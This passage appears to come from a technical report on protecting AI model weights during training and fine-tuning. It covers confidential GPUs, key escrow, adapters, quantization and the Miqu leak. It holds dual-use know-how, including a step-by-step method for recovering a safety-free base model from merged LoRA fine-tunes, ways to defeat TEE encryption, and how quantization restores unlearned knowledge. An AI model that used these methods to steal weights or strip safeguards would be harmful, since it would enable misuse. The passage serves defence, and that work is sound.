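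The developer must also guard against losing keys. If the key service fails and no copy of its master secret exists, the developer loses every checkpoint of a run that may have cost tens of millions of dollars. A standard remedy is to split the secret among several people so that, for example, any three of five officers can recover it. The software picks random numbers a and b for the curve y = s + ax + bx², where s is the secret, and gives each officer a different point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and therefore s, but two points are consistent with every possible value of s. (The real arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime.) The officers should rebuild the secret only inside a TEE and rehearse the recovery on a worthless checkpoint before the run begins.

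Escrow of this kind conflicts with RAND's SL4 rule that the key must never leave the TEE that generated it. Followed literally, however, that rule makes the training run depend on one machine. A developer can instead run a second key service in another TEE and send it the master secret only after attestation. This comes closer to the rule than having officers hold shares, and the run can still survive a hardware failure.

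Routine maintenance can also lock a developer out. New firmware changes a machine's measurement, so someone must add the new value to the policy before the update. A TEE does not keep a checkpoint available, because an administrator who cannot read the files may still be able to delete them. At least one recent encrypted copy should be stored where the cluster's administrators have no access.

### Which accelerators can do this

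Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support work spread over several GPUs. Two months later, Asad and Grunseid published training results from eight Blackwell B200 GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, with encrypted traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a server. Their results show that confidential computing can support multi-GPU training within a single server.

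Ansari's statement comes from an earlier paper, which also reported that NVIDIA had suggested adding the feature in its next generation. The statement is consistent with tests of the previous generation, Hopper. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) could attach only one GPU to a protected virtual machine, although their server held eight H100s.

It is still unclear how much confidential mode slows frontier training, which uses thousands of GPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, but they explain why it will be slower. Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which normally lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Data must instead go from the GPU to its server's CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the second GPU, with encryption on each leg.

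Large clusters commonly give each GPU its own 400-gigabit network connection, which carries 50 GB/s. If the path through the processor carries only 10 GB/s, traffic between servers takes five times as long. If an ordinary run spends 10 percent of each step waiting for that traffic, a rough estimate is that each step would take 40 percent longer, before counting any slowdown within each server. Training software can offset some of the delay by computing while it communicates, so only a test on several servers can give a reliable figure.

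A standard called TDISP should remove the detour by letting a GPU and a network card join a TEE directly. Intel and AMD have specified their own versions, but Schambach and colleagues report that NVIDIA's confidential GPUs do not yet support them.

All of these measurements are from NVIDIA hardware, although several large developers also train on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Gu and colleagues mention research designs for Graphcore's IPUs and for neural processing units, and note that researchers have more freedom to change that hardware. Thiergart and colleagues favor Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend chips in which the accelerator controls access to its own memory and the processor does not need to be trusted. These are paper or laboratory designs, and none has a measured overhead for training a large model.

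A developer can ask any chipmaker whether its chips meet the requirements set out by Thiergart and colleagues. Each chip should have an identity fixed during manufacture, be able to attest, deny the host access to its memory whatever the host's software does, and encrypt traffic to other chips. New hardware features take years to reach production, so the answers matter when a developer is choosing its next cluster.

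### The measured cost of confidential training

Published slowdowns from training in confidential mode range from about 10 percent to more than 40-fold. The low figures come from Asad and Grunseid, who ran the same training job on the same server with confidential mode on and off. The high figures come from *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025). Lee, Wang and colleagues wrote their own encryption code to imitate confidential mode because NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for using it across several GPUs. On a single H100, their results for language models were within 1.3 percent of those from real confidential mode, on average.

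| Study | Hardware | Training workload | Step time compared with no TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s, real TEE | Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion weights | 1.11× |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s, real TEE | Dense model, 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 1.13× |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s, real TEE | Same dense model, 8-bit | 1.24× |
| Lee and colleagues | 4 GPUs, emulated | Average of six small models, default settings | 8.68× |
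| Lee and colleagues | 4 GPUs, emulated | GPT-2-XL, default settings | 41.6× |
| Lee and colleagues | 4 GPUs, emulated | GPT-2-XL, larger messages | 3.03× |

Nearly all of the slowdown comes from GPUs exchanging data, so the studies' results differ because of how often the GPUs do this and how fast they can encrypt. In the emulated tests, each GPU held a full copy of the model, worked on different examples, and then averaged its gradients with the others. With n GPUs in a ring, each GPU must perform 4(n − 1) encryption, decryption or authentication operations per round of averaging. GPT-2-XL needs 142 rounds per training step, so with four GPUs, each performs 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations per step.

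Lee and colleagues cut the slowdown to 3.03× by packing the gradients into fewer, larger messages. When they split GPT-2-XL across two GPUs, so that each exchanged only part of the model, the slowdown was 21 percent. The GPT-2 tests also used a single example per GPU at a time, which makes the slowdown larger because there is little computation relative to communication.

On the B200s, encryption reduced the speed of collective exchanges such as averaging by about 10 percent. This is consistent with the 11 to 13 percent slowdown for training, and it is the better guide for a developer buying current hardware. If the cost of a run is proportional to its length, a 13 percent slowdown would add about $10 million to the $78 million that RAND reports for GPT-4. Traffic between servers would add to that.

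Confidential training also makes a run harder to speed up. NVIDIA disables detailed GPU profiling in confidential mode, because precise timings could reveal protected data. Engineers would have to look for slow code by running a less sensitive model on an unprotected machine.

The slowdown from protecting inference is a poor guide to the slowdown from protecting training. Asad and Grunseid measured an inference slowdown of about 1.5 percent on four B200s and 3 percent on eight for a well-configured 229-billion-weight model, but 34 to 39 percent for a smaller model on one GPU with unmodified serving software. On an H200, Schambach and colleagues found overheads of 35 to 63 percent for an 8-billion-weight model, lowest at the largest batch size. Much of the inference slowdown comes from small, frequent exchanges between processor and GPU, which better software can avoid, whereas the training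 slowdown comes from encrypted traffic between GPUs, which Asad and Grunseid regard as a minimum set by the hardware.

### Keeping the model in a CPU TEE and computing on ordinary GPUs

Most GPUs in use have no TEE, or have one that covers a single chip. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests a partial design for such machines. A CPU TEE keeps the official copy of the model and the optimizer state, ordinary GPUs compute the gradients, and the TEE applies the update. In tests on language tasks, this took 4.4 to 14.9 percent longer than the same training without a TEE. Training entirely inside the CPU TEE took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long.

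The design was meant to prove that a company had trained honestly. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a model, partly by adding noise to the gradients. Since noise makes the model worse, a company might secretly leave it out. The TEE therefore adds the noise itself and recomputes a random sample of steps to catch false gradients. If it checks each step with probability p, it catches at least one of M falsified steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M. For example, if it checks 5 percent of steps and the company falsifies 50, it has about a 92 percent chance of catching at least one.

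The design does not hide the weights, because a GPU cannot compute gradients without them. Anyone who controls the host can copy the model from GPU memory at any step. In an ordinary run without added noise, they could also record every gradient and work out the optimizer's averages. The design would still let the TEE encrypt each checkpoint before it reached storage. This would stop a researcher with access to the storage from obtaining the model, but not an administrator of the training servers.

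The overhead may not carry over to pretraining either. The language-model tests involved fine-tuning small models such as GPT-2-medium by training only low-rank adapters, so little data moved between the GPU and the TEE. This arrangement would help a developer more as a check against gradient sabotage than as protection for the weights.

### Attacks that confidential hardware leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues note that a Blackwell GPU relies on the CPU TEE to help isolate its memory and verify its code. The GPU's driver and configuration software run in that TEE. Gu and colleagues conclude that compromising the protected virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection, and they cite a series of published flaws in AMD's and Intel's TEEs. Checkpoints are especially exposed to such flaws because each save places the whole training state unencrypted in CPU memory. The draft SL5 standard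 instead calls for accelerators that encrypt data themselves before the host can access it.

Physical attacks are a second weakness. NVIDIA's threat model includes attackers who can tap the PCIe link, reflash firmware or remove a GPU, but it excludes sophisticated attacks such as opening the chip package to probe the memory inside, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Attacks on the processor's memory have proved easier. In 2025, several academic teams showed that a cheap device inserted between a server's processor and its memory modules could defeat the encryption in current TEEs, and some recovered the keys that sign attestations. Someone with such a key could make an ordinary computer pass as an approved TEE and get the checkpoint's key from the key service.

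These attacks require access to the machine, which a developer's own datacenter technicians have. The key service can help by accepting attestations only from listed processors that the developer owns, and only over the training network. Locked racks, cameras and a rule that nobody works alone near the servers help guard against attacks the key service doesn't stop. Thiergart and colleagues also call for shielded rack enclosures and tamper protection on the accelerator itself.

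A thief may also be able to extract data by combining operations that are individually permitted. Thiergart and colleagues warn of these composition attacks and say that current accelerators have no mechanism to stop them. One defense is to approve only a few large GPU programs that reviewers have checked in combination. This works better for a stable production run than for a research team that changes its code every day.

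### Training across several sites

Some developers want to spread one training run over several datacenters because no single site has enough power or chips. The draft SL5 standard makes this very difficult. Its single-facility rule prevents a Weight Enclave from spanning sites. The standard also forbids direct network connections between enclaves, so data can move between them only on physical media or within the outbound limit.

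In the one-trillion-weight example, one full set of gradients in 16-bit numbers takes up 2 TB. Sending it once would take 40 months at 50 GB a month, RAND's SL5 benchmark for an isolated network. A courier with encrypted drives could deliver one set a day, but an ordinary run with 18-second steps exchanges gradients 4,800 times a day.

Some training methods require less frequent communication. Ansari reports that startups have used them to pretrain models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. These methods still rely on a network connection and have worked at about a hundredth of the example's size. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that several sites could run reinforcement learning and exchange gradients once a day on physical media. This is more plausible than splitting pretraining across sites, because each site can spend most of the day generating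 and scoring answers.

The rule would also force a developer that runs evaluations and rollout machines in other datacenters, as ByteDance does, to move both into the training facility or accept much slower updates. Developers would have to transport off-site backups of a 12 TB checkpoint on drives.

The wider SL5 network, which surrounds the enclaves, may span several sites over links that pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such links could also be made safe enough for weights. A developer that expects to need SL5 for its next model should plan for one site that can hold the whole run, since a new datacenter takes years to build and the rule may not have changed by then.

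## Protecting fine-tuned models and adapters

After pretraining, a developer trains the model many more times to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests, suit a customer, or test a researcher's idea. These runs are far shorter than pretraining, but each one reads the base model's weights and writes a new file. How much protection that file needs depends mainly on whether it holds the whole model or only the changes to the base model.

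### Full fine-tunes, merged models and adapters

In full fine-tuning every weight can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the common adapter method mentioned earlier, trains far fewer numbers. Take a layer that receives d_in numbers and returns d_out. Its weights form a matrix W with d_in × d_out entries. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices, A with r rows and d_in columns, and B with d_out rows and r columns. For an input x, the layer then computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. The adapter consists of A and B, so its size is

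r × d_in + r × d_out = r × (d_in + d_out).

For a 16,384 by 16,384 layer at rank r = 16, that comes to about 0.5 million numbers, or 0.2 percent of the 268 million in W. In a square layer of width d the share is 2r/d, so it shrinks as models get wider. If the one-trillion-weight example model consisted entirely of layers 16,384 wide, a rank-16 adapter for all of them would hold about 2 billion numbers and take up 3.9 GB at 16 bits each. Many adapters are smaller because they change only some layers.

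Engineers often merge an adapter into the base model by computing W' = W + BA and saving the result, which removes the extra multiplication when the model runs. The merged file is as large as the base and looks like a full fine-tune, but it differs from the base only by a low-rank change.

| File | Size in the example | What a thief gains without the base model | What a thief gains with the base model |
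|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tune | 2 TB | A working model with most of the base's abilities | The same, plus a record of which weights the training changed |
| Merged model | 2 TB | A working model with most of the base's abilities | The same, plus the adapter, by subtracting the base |
| Adapter | 3.9 GB | Nothing that runs, though the file shows which layers the training changed | The complete fine-tune |

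The last row shows why the protection an adapter needs depends heavily on its base model. If anyone can download the base, the adapter is the only secret, and whoever steals it has the complete fine-tuned model. If the base is secret, a stolen adapter is useless until the base leaks too, but the thief can keep it until then. Someone who can read both a merged model and its adapter can also recover the base, apart from rounding error, by computing W' − BA.

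A developer can avoid much of this by leaving adapters unmerged. Two hundred merged fine-tunes of the example model take up 400 TB, and each is a complete model to guard, whereas 200 adapters take up less than 1 TB and share one copy of the base model. Leaving adapters unmerged adds a little computation to each request.

### Recovering a base model from its fine-tunes

A company might release several fine-tunes of a model and hold back the base, because the base has had no safety training. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that this can fail if the fine-tunes are merged LoRA models. The attacker needs only the merged files, and the method handles each layer separately:

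1. Average the fine-tuned versions of the layer. This is the first guess at the base.
2. Subtract the guess from each fine-tune and keep only the r strongest patterns in what remains. (A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, ranks a matrix's patterns by strength.) The result is an estimate of that fine-tune's BA.
3. Subtract each estimated change from its fine-tune and average the results. This is a better guess at the base.
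4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

The method works because every fine-tune contains the same original weights W plus a different small change of rank r. Two fine-tunes are not enough to identify W. If their changes are M₁ and M₂, then W + M₁ + M₂ fits equally well, because subtracting it from the two fine-tunes leaves −M₂ and −M₁, which also have rank r. With three or more fine-tunes whose changes are unrelated, W is the only solution in exact arithmetic. The experiments used more than three fine-tunes.

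| Model | Fine-tunes used | Typical error per weight if the attacker just uses one fine-tune | Typical error per weight after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, an image classifier | 5 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, trained on example conversations | 12 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, trained on human preferences | 8 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

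These errors, converted here from the logarithms in the paper, are smaller than the rounding error in an ordinary 16-bit file. They are averages on a logarithmic scale, so they hide a few layers that the method recovered poorly. The recovered Mistral models gave answers very close to the originals'. The attack on Mistral-7B took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards, without using training data or running the model. The Stable Diffusion fine-tunes came from a public marketplace, so the attack doesn't depend on fine-tunes made for the experiment.

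The attacker does not need to know the ranks in advance. The difference between two fine-tunes has a rank no higher than the sum of their ranks, and Horwitz and colleagues worked out every rank correctly from enough of these pairs in hundreds of trials. The same subtraction shows whether two models share a base. It identified a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.4 among fine-tunes of version 1.5, because the difference between that model and the others had full rank. A security team could use this test to find which model family an unlabelled file belongs to.

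The method covers only LoRA fine-tunes, and Horwitz and colleagues expect full fine-tunes to be the hardest case. The largest model they tested has 7 billion weights. Little follow-up seems to have been published, so it is unclear whether the attack scales to frontier models or whether anyone has found a defense. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defense, and they expected later methods to need fewer fine-tunes. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on releasing only four as protection.

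The order of training matters more, because the attack recovers the last version that all the fine-tunes have in common. If a developer adds safety training separately to each variant through LoRA, that version is the unsafe base. If the developer safety-trains the model before making the variants, the attacker recovers a model that already has the safety training. This follows from the method, though the experiments did not compare the two orders. By the same reasoning, if a developer uses LoRA to remove dangerous knowledge from each released variant, the attack would restore that knowledge.

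Inside a company, recovering the base model from merged fine-tunes is mainly a concern when the fine-tunes are less protected than the base. If each new file inherits its parent's strictest label, the fine-tunes are at least as well protected, and a thief who gets one already has most of what the base offers. That rule fails when someone lowers the labels one at a time. A reviewer might reasonably decide that one customer's merged model is harmless and do the same for ten more, but together the eleven files could reveal the base. Anyone who lowers a label should first check how many other merged models from the same base have already had theirs lowered.

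### Versions without safety training

Developers also make "helpful-only" versions of a model, which are trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests. Testers usually use these to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, because they learn little from a refusal. They may train such a version further on material from the dangerous field, to see how far an attacker could push it. The resulting model may know more than the one the public uses.

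Such a file is often used only for internal research and has a short life. A developer that grades files by whether customers use them will rank it near the bottom, even though it could do at least as much harm as the released model.

How useful a stolen fine-tuned model is to a thief depends on what else the thief could get. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and report that people have already tuned thousands of open text models to do this. Someone who steals the weights of the released version can do the same, so stealing a helpful-only version mostly saves them that work. A version trained on dangerous material is more useful, because the thief may not have the data or expertise to reproduce it.

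The gap is probably widest for people who misuse a model without stealing its weights. An employee who can send prompts to the helpful-only model gets answers that the public service would refuse. Attestation-gated key release doesn't prevent this, because the approved inference program is working as intended. A developer therefore has to control who can query these versions as well as who can read their weights. It can run them on a few named machines, limit each test to a list of people, log every prompt, and have the key service stop releasing the key when the test ends. Copies sent to outside evaluators need similar limits, which a later section covers.

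Adapters make access to fine-tuned models harder to control. A helpful-only version of a model can be a single adapter of a few gigabytes, loaded beside a base model that many teams are allowed to use. A registry that lists only complete models would omit it. The inference program should load only adapters whose hashes are on an approved list, and the list should specify which users may load each adapter.

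Pretraining data also affects the risk. Casper and colleagues report evidence that leaving entire scientific fields out of it can produce safeguards that better withstand later tampering, although one test on an OpenAI open-weight model found filtering ineffective. If filtering works, removing a filtered model's refusals reveals less, and the fine-tune that restored the missing knowledge needs the most protection.

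### A protected fine-tuning job

In a fine-tuning job, a customer may own the training data while the developer owns the base model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an organization that adapts a model using proprietary data may own the resulting model. Neither party should have to trust the other's staff, so each releases its own key. The sequence below combines designs from several sources.

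1. Reviewers approve a training program and record its measurement.
2. The customer, or the researcher, encrypts the dataset so that only the approved program can open it. In the product that Phala's *Private Training* describes, each data owner derives an encryption key from the fingerprint of the approved build, which covers the framework, the training script and the settings file.
3. A scanning program, also inside a TEE, checks the data for poisoned examples.
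4. The training program starts in a TEE and produces an attestation. The developer's key service and the customer each check it. The developer then releases the key to the base model and the customer the key to the data.
5. The program trains the model in protected memory. Any checkpoints it saves follow the procedure for pretraining checkpoints.
6. The program checks that its output is the kind of file the job declared, for example a rank-16 adapter for named layers, and rejects anything of another size.
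7. It writes a registry entry with the output's parents, hash and inherited label, encrypts the output with a new key, and only then lets the file leave protected memory.
8. An inference program gets that key only after its own attestation, and checks the hash of the adapter before using it.

Step 3 can conflict with a customer's confidentiality requirements. Thiergart and colleagues require all outside data to be held in a separate staging area for automated screening, and they want people to review the data the scanner flags. A customer who has encrypted the data to keep the developer's staff from seeing it may not allow that review. The developer can reject flagged examples automatically, which would discard some harmless ones, or agree with the customer beforehand on who may see them.

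Step 6 deals with a less obvious risk, which is that a dishonest program could use its output file to smuggle out other data, such as pieces of the base model disguised as an adapter. At 3.9 GB per job, 128 jobs could leak a 4-bit copy of the example model. Checking the file's size limits how much each job can leak but does not prevent the leak. It is safer to keep the output inside the enclave. An adapter for a secret base model is useless anywhere else, so it can stay in the same enclave as the base. There is a good reason to release an adapter only if it is for an open model, since a customer may want to run it elsewhere.

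Several of these steps already work on a small scale. Oasis's *Verifiable AI* describes training a LoRA adapter for Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3 in a protected virtual machine on an AMD server with one H100, after checking the machine's starting disk and the GPU's attestation. The model in the example has 125 times as many weights. Oasis and Phala promote this technology.

The best evidence for steps 4 and 8 comes from work on inference. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a service with a public base model and a private adapter on an Intel processor. The client and the adapter's owner each connect to the service separately, send a fresh challenge, and check that the encryption key of their connection belongs to the attested machine. The service loads the same bytes it verified, so nobody can swap the adapter in between. The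 checks rejected altered software before it received any secrets, and the service's answers in 400 test dialogues matched those of unprotected software word for word.

Li and colleagues measured an overhead of about 0.9 percent by comparing two programs inside the same TEE, so the figure covers the verification and the service around the model but not the TEE itself. Their cloud platform reported that its security software was out of date, and they had to write a policy that accepted it. Other developers will face the same choice, and an attacker benefits each time they accept an old version.

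Memory is less of an obstacle for adapters than for full fine-tunes. An eight-GPU Blackwell server has about 1.46 TB of usable GPU memory. At 12 bytes per weight, a full fine-tune fits only if the model has fewer than about 120 billion weights, before counting activations. With LoRA, the frozen base needs no optimizer state. Stored at 8 bits, the one-trillion-weight model takes up 1 TB, and the adapter with its optimizer state adds 23 GB, so the job could fit in one confidential server.

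### Values that leak during training

Encrypting the data, the base model and the output is not enough if the job reveals other values. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied protocols that let a data owner and an adapter's owner train together without sharing their secrets. Three existing designs gave the data owner some intermediate results at each step, either hidden representations (activations inside the model) or logits. Xie and colleagues took the role of a data owner who sets up an adapter of the same shape and adjusts it until it reproduces those values.

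When the attacker used hidden representations from one batch of 32 examples, the copied adapter matched the original's answers on 99.2 percent of test inputs in a task of judging whether a film review is positive. When the attacker used logits, agreement was about 94 percent, and the attacker also had to add public sentences to its own batches as extra queries. Observing the last 100 steps instead of one added at most 2.5 points.

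In the three easier tasks, a baseline model that the data owner trained alone on its own examples already agreed on up to 92.2 percent of inputs, so the logits added little. In the hardest task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the baseline reached at most 72.4 percent and the attack reached 82.9 to 93 percent. All the tests used RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model with about 350 million weights, on classification tasks. A chatbot's adapter may be harder to copy.

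The main lesson for developers is to restrict debugging output. If a training program returns logits or activations for each example, the researcher or customer who reads them can use them to copy the adapter, even if every file is encrypted. Reviewers should allow summary figures, such as the average loss over a few hundred steps, and treat values for single examples as protected. The customer can still learn something from the finished model's answers, a risk that Li and colleagues leave out of their threat model.

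Xie and colleagues' solution is to split every number into two random shares, one for each party, and train without ever combining them. Accuracy stayed within 1.7 points of ordinary training. The method is a proof of concept for small models, and a TEE is more realistic for a frontier developer.

### Protecting many small experiments

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that fine-tuning and similar post-training steps "require equivalent protection" to inference. They note that most current work on confidential computing covers inference, and call for frameworks that make it practical for fine-tuning. The main argument for equivalent protection is that a fine-tuning job holds the same weights in memory as an inference server, so a thief will choose whichever is less protected. Fine-tuning also gives more people a reason to access the weights, and it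 produces the versions without safeguards.

The objection to having two people review every code change is the number of jobs. If researchers start 200 experiments a day, all with changed code, and two reviewers spend half an hour each on every one, the reviews take 200 hours a day, or 25 people working full time. If nine out of ten experiments reuse an approved program and change only the data and a few settings, two or three people are enough.

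Phala's build fingerprint includes the settings file, so changing the learning rate requires a new approval. This suits a customer who wants proof of exactly how a model was trained, but it would slow a research team badly. For internal work, the developer can approve the program once and let researchers choose settings from a fixed list, such as the rank, the layers, the learning rate and the number of steps. The list must not include anything that acts as code, because a setting that accepts any loss function, for example, would let an engineer extract the weights as described earlier.

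The hardware adds less overhead. Asad and Grunseid found that starting a program on a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, or about 31 microseconds longer in a group of eight GPUs. A training step with 5,000 such starts could take 0.06 seconds longer on one GPU. That is negligible in a ten-second step but noticeable in a quick test whose steps take a third of a second.

Some researchers prefer to fine-tune outside the TEE and check the work afterwards. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which ordinary GPUs do the training and save the model's state at regular points, and a TEE later repeats a random sample of the work to catch cheating. Jin and colleagues chose this method because they thought whole fine-tuning runs were too large for a TEE. Asad and Grunseid's results from eight GPUs, published three months later,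 weaken that argument for models of up to about 40 billion weights.

The design addresses a different concern, because the provider still has plaintext access to the weights throughout. It also creates more copies. A full fine-tune of the example model that saved its weights and optimizer state every three steps for 3,000 steps would write about 12 PB, and an adapter's run would write about 23 TB. A developer that wants to offer its customers auditable training should include these saved states in its inventory.

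The draft SL5 standard bans interactive coding inside the Weight Enclave, which adds to the burden of fine-tuning covered models. Thiergart and colleagues also list as an open question whether their strictest checks on the order of GPU operations are workable for fine-tuning at all. They allow lower-risk models to run outside the enclave, which leaves room for research there.

A developer can run most experiments on a smaller model and move only the promising ones to the covered model, through an approved program. Some findings will not carry over from the small model, and the team will have to repeat that work on the covered model. This takes researchers more time, but it seems better than lighter protection for all fine-tuning, because one weakly protected job that loads the covered model exposes the whole model.

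## Protecting quantized and distilled copies

Developers usually make smaller versions of a model before putting it into service, because a smaller model needs fewer GPUs and answers faster. They can round the existing model's weights (quantization) or train a smaller model to imitate it (distillation). Either way, a thief has less data to carry out. A quantized copy is still the same model, so the protection it needs depends on how much ability survives the rounding, while the protection a distilled model needs depends on what it has learned.

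### How quantization works

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, handles weights in small groups, often of 128. It finds the largest absolute value in the group and divides the range into equal steps. With N bits per weight, the step size is

s = max|w| / 2^(N − 1).

If the largest weight in a group is 0.8, the step is 0.00625 at 8 bits and 0.1 at 4 bits. A weight of 0.34 is rounded to 54 steps (0.3375) at 8 bits and 3 steps (0.3) at 4 bits. The file stores these whole numbers and one step size per group. If the step size takes 16 bits and a group has 128 weights, it adds an eighth of a bit per weight.

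Better methods run sample text through the model and choose the rounding that least disturbs each layer's output. The conversion program therefore needs plaintext access to the weights, and the developer should run it in a TEE like any other program that reads them. Some methods also need records of the model at work. For example, *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) tuned the rounding on sessions in which the 16-bit model worked on software projects. These records need protection too, because someone could use them to train an imitation of the model.

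### How much ability survives

Quantizing a model to 8 bits reduces its accuracy only slightly. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarizes more than 500,000 tests by Kurtic and colleagues on Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. An 8-bit floating-point format caused no measurable loss of accuracy, and 8-bit integers reduced accuracy by 1 to 3 percent. Models with 4-bit weights often did as well as the 8-bit versions.

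Newer tests on harder tasks show where ability starts to fall. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compares several rounding methods on six reasoning benchmarks. Kim tested an open model with 27 billion weights on AIME, a mathematics competition, and on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that each take an AI agent about 150 tool calls. The ranges in the table run from the worst rounding method to the best, and a dash means the study reports no result of its own.

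| Study, model and test | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2.5 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, average of six benchmarks (%) | 72.5 | 61.2–73.2 | 45.7–67.1 | – | – |
| Lian and colleagues, Qwen3-30B, average of six benchmarks (%) | 74.8 | 74.1–77.3 | 64.4–74.7 | – | – |
| Kim, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSWE tasks solved (of 113) | 44 | – | 47 | 46 | 33 |
| Kim, Qwen3.8-27B, AIME (%) | 97.7 | – | 98.3 | 96.5 | 86.0 |

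The 30-billion-weight model lost almost no accuracy at 4 bits, and Kim's files matched the original down to 2.5 bits. Kim also cites results in which NVIDIA's 4-bit version of the 27-billion-weight model solved at least as many DeepSWE tasks as the original. But the samples are small. Lian and colleagues used 100 questions per benchmark, and only 30 for AIME. Kim gave each model one attempt per DeepSWE task, so the 2.5-bit version could really be about five points worse than the original.

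The rounding method can matter more than the number of bits. Kim cites tests from Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized models, in which earlier files of the same model at 3 bits or fewer solved at most 72 percent as many DeepSWE tasks as the 16-bit version. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 95.3 percent to 92.1 percent at 4 bits, but to 65.1 percent under one 8-bit scheme. A thief can choose the method, so a developer should plan around the best published result at each size.

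Some evidence points to larger losses. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found substantial losses at 4 bits in some of the five models it tested. The study tuned the rounding on 128 samples of general text, a practice Kim considers a poor fit for demanding tasks. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites a study by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit agents lost 1 to 3 percent on tool use but 10 to 15 percent on real-world application tasks.

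Benchmark scores can also hide damage from quantization. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) describes 4-bit agents that scored the same as the originals but made more failed tool calls. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per episode, so the agents could recover. Lian and colleagues found that quantized models also reason at greater length. At 3 bits, the 30-billion-weight model wrote 19 to 60 percent more reasoning than the original. These faults would annoy a paying customer, but a thief can let the model try again.

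A quantized copy at 2.5 bits per weight or more should therefore keep its source's label. It is a poor starting point for more pretraining, but a thief can still run and fine-tune it. RAND's 2024 advice was to assume that a thief will take four bits of each weight, which now looks too high. Kim's results come from one mid-sized model. *Towards Green AI* (2026) reports that larger models tend to tolerate rounding better, but it compared only small models. Until someone publishes similar tests on a frontier model, 2.5 bits is a reasonable planning figure.

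Protecting the quantized copy should add less overhead than protecting the original. The one-trillion-weight example model fits in one eight-GPU Blackwell server at 8 or 4 bits per weight but not at 16, so the smaller copies avoid the slow encrypted traffic between servers.

### When rounding brings back removed knowledge

A quantized copy can be more dangerous than its source because coarse rounding can undo unlearning. Developers sometimes use unlearning, a kind of fine-tuning, to make a model forget selected material, such as hazardous biology. It changes each weight only slightly, to avoid damaging the model's other abilities. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains how rounding can erase these small changes. Suppose unlearning moves the weight of 0.34 in the earlier example to 0.32. At 8 bits the two values round to different numbers, 54 and 51 steps.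 At 4 bits both round to 3 steps, so the change disappears. If this happens to most weights, the 4-bit copy is nearly the same as a 4-bit copy of the model before unlearning.

Quantization can restore much of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested several unlearning methods and found that models kept an average of 21 percent of that knowledge at full precision and 83 percent after 4-bit rounding. Newer methods may avoid the problem. *KUDA* (2026) presents one whose unlearning survived rounding to 8 and 4 bits, including on a test of hazardous knowledge.

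Before lowering an unlearned model's label because it scored low on a test of dangerous knowledge, a reviewer should also test a 4-bit copy. If labels are inherited automatically, the copy would get the same lower label without being tested. This applies even if nobody plans to release a 4-bit copy, because someone who steals the model could quantize it.

### Leaks of quantized copies

In January 2024 a leaked quantized model called Miqu-1-70B appeared on the forum 4chan. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed its origin on January 31, according to TechBriefly (2024). VentureBeat quotes him as saying that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized, watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had retrained that model from Meta's Llama 2 to start work with a few customers quickly.

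The Decoder reported that the quantized copy still equaled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, in most early community tests, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 scored higher. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 35 GB and fits on a USB stick. A watermark can help a developer trace such a leak, but it did not prevent this one. If Mistral had released the decryption key only to a TEE on the customer's servers, the customer could have used the model without giving any employee access to the unencrypted weights.

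Newer claims are harder to assess. In November 2026, an anonymous user uploaded files to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and described them as a 4-bit evaluation copy of an unreleased Anthropic model. The uploader pointed to the files' internal consistency, but anyone can produce random numbers in the right format, so consistency is not evidence of a leak. A developer that keeps a registry and watermarks its copies could settle such a claim by checking a few of the files.

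### Compressing weights for theft

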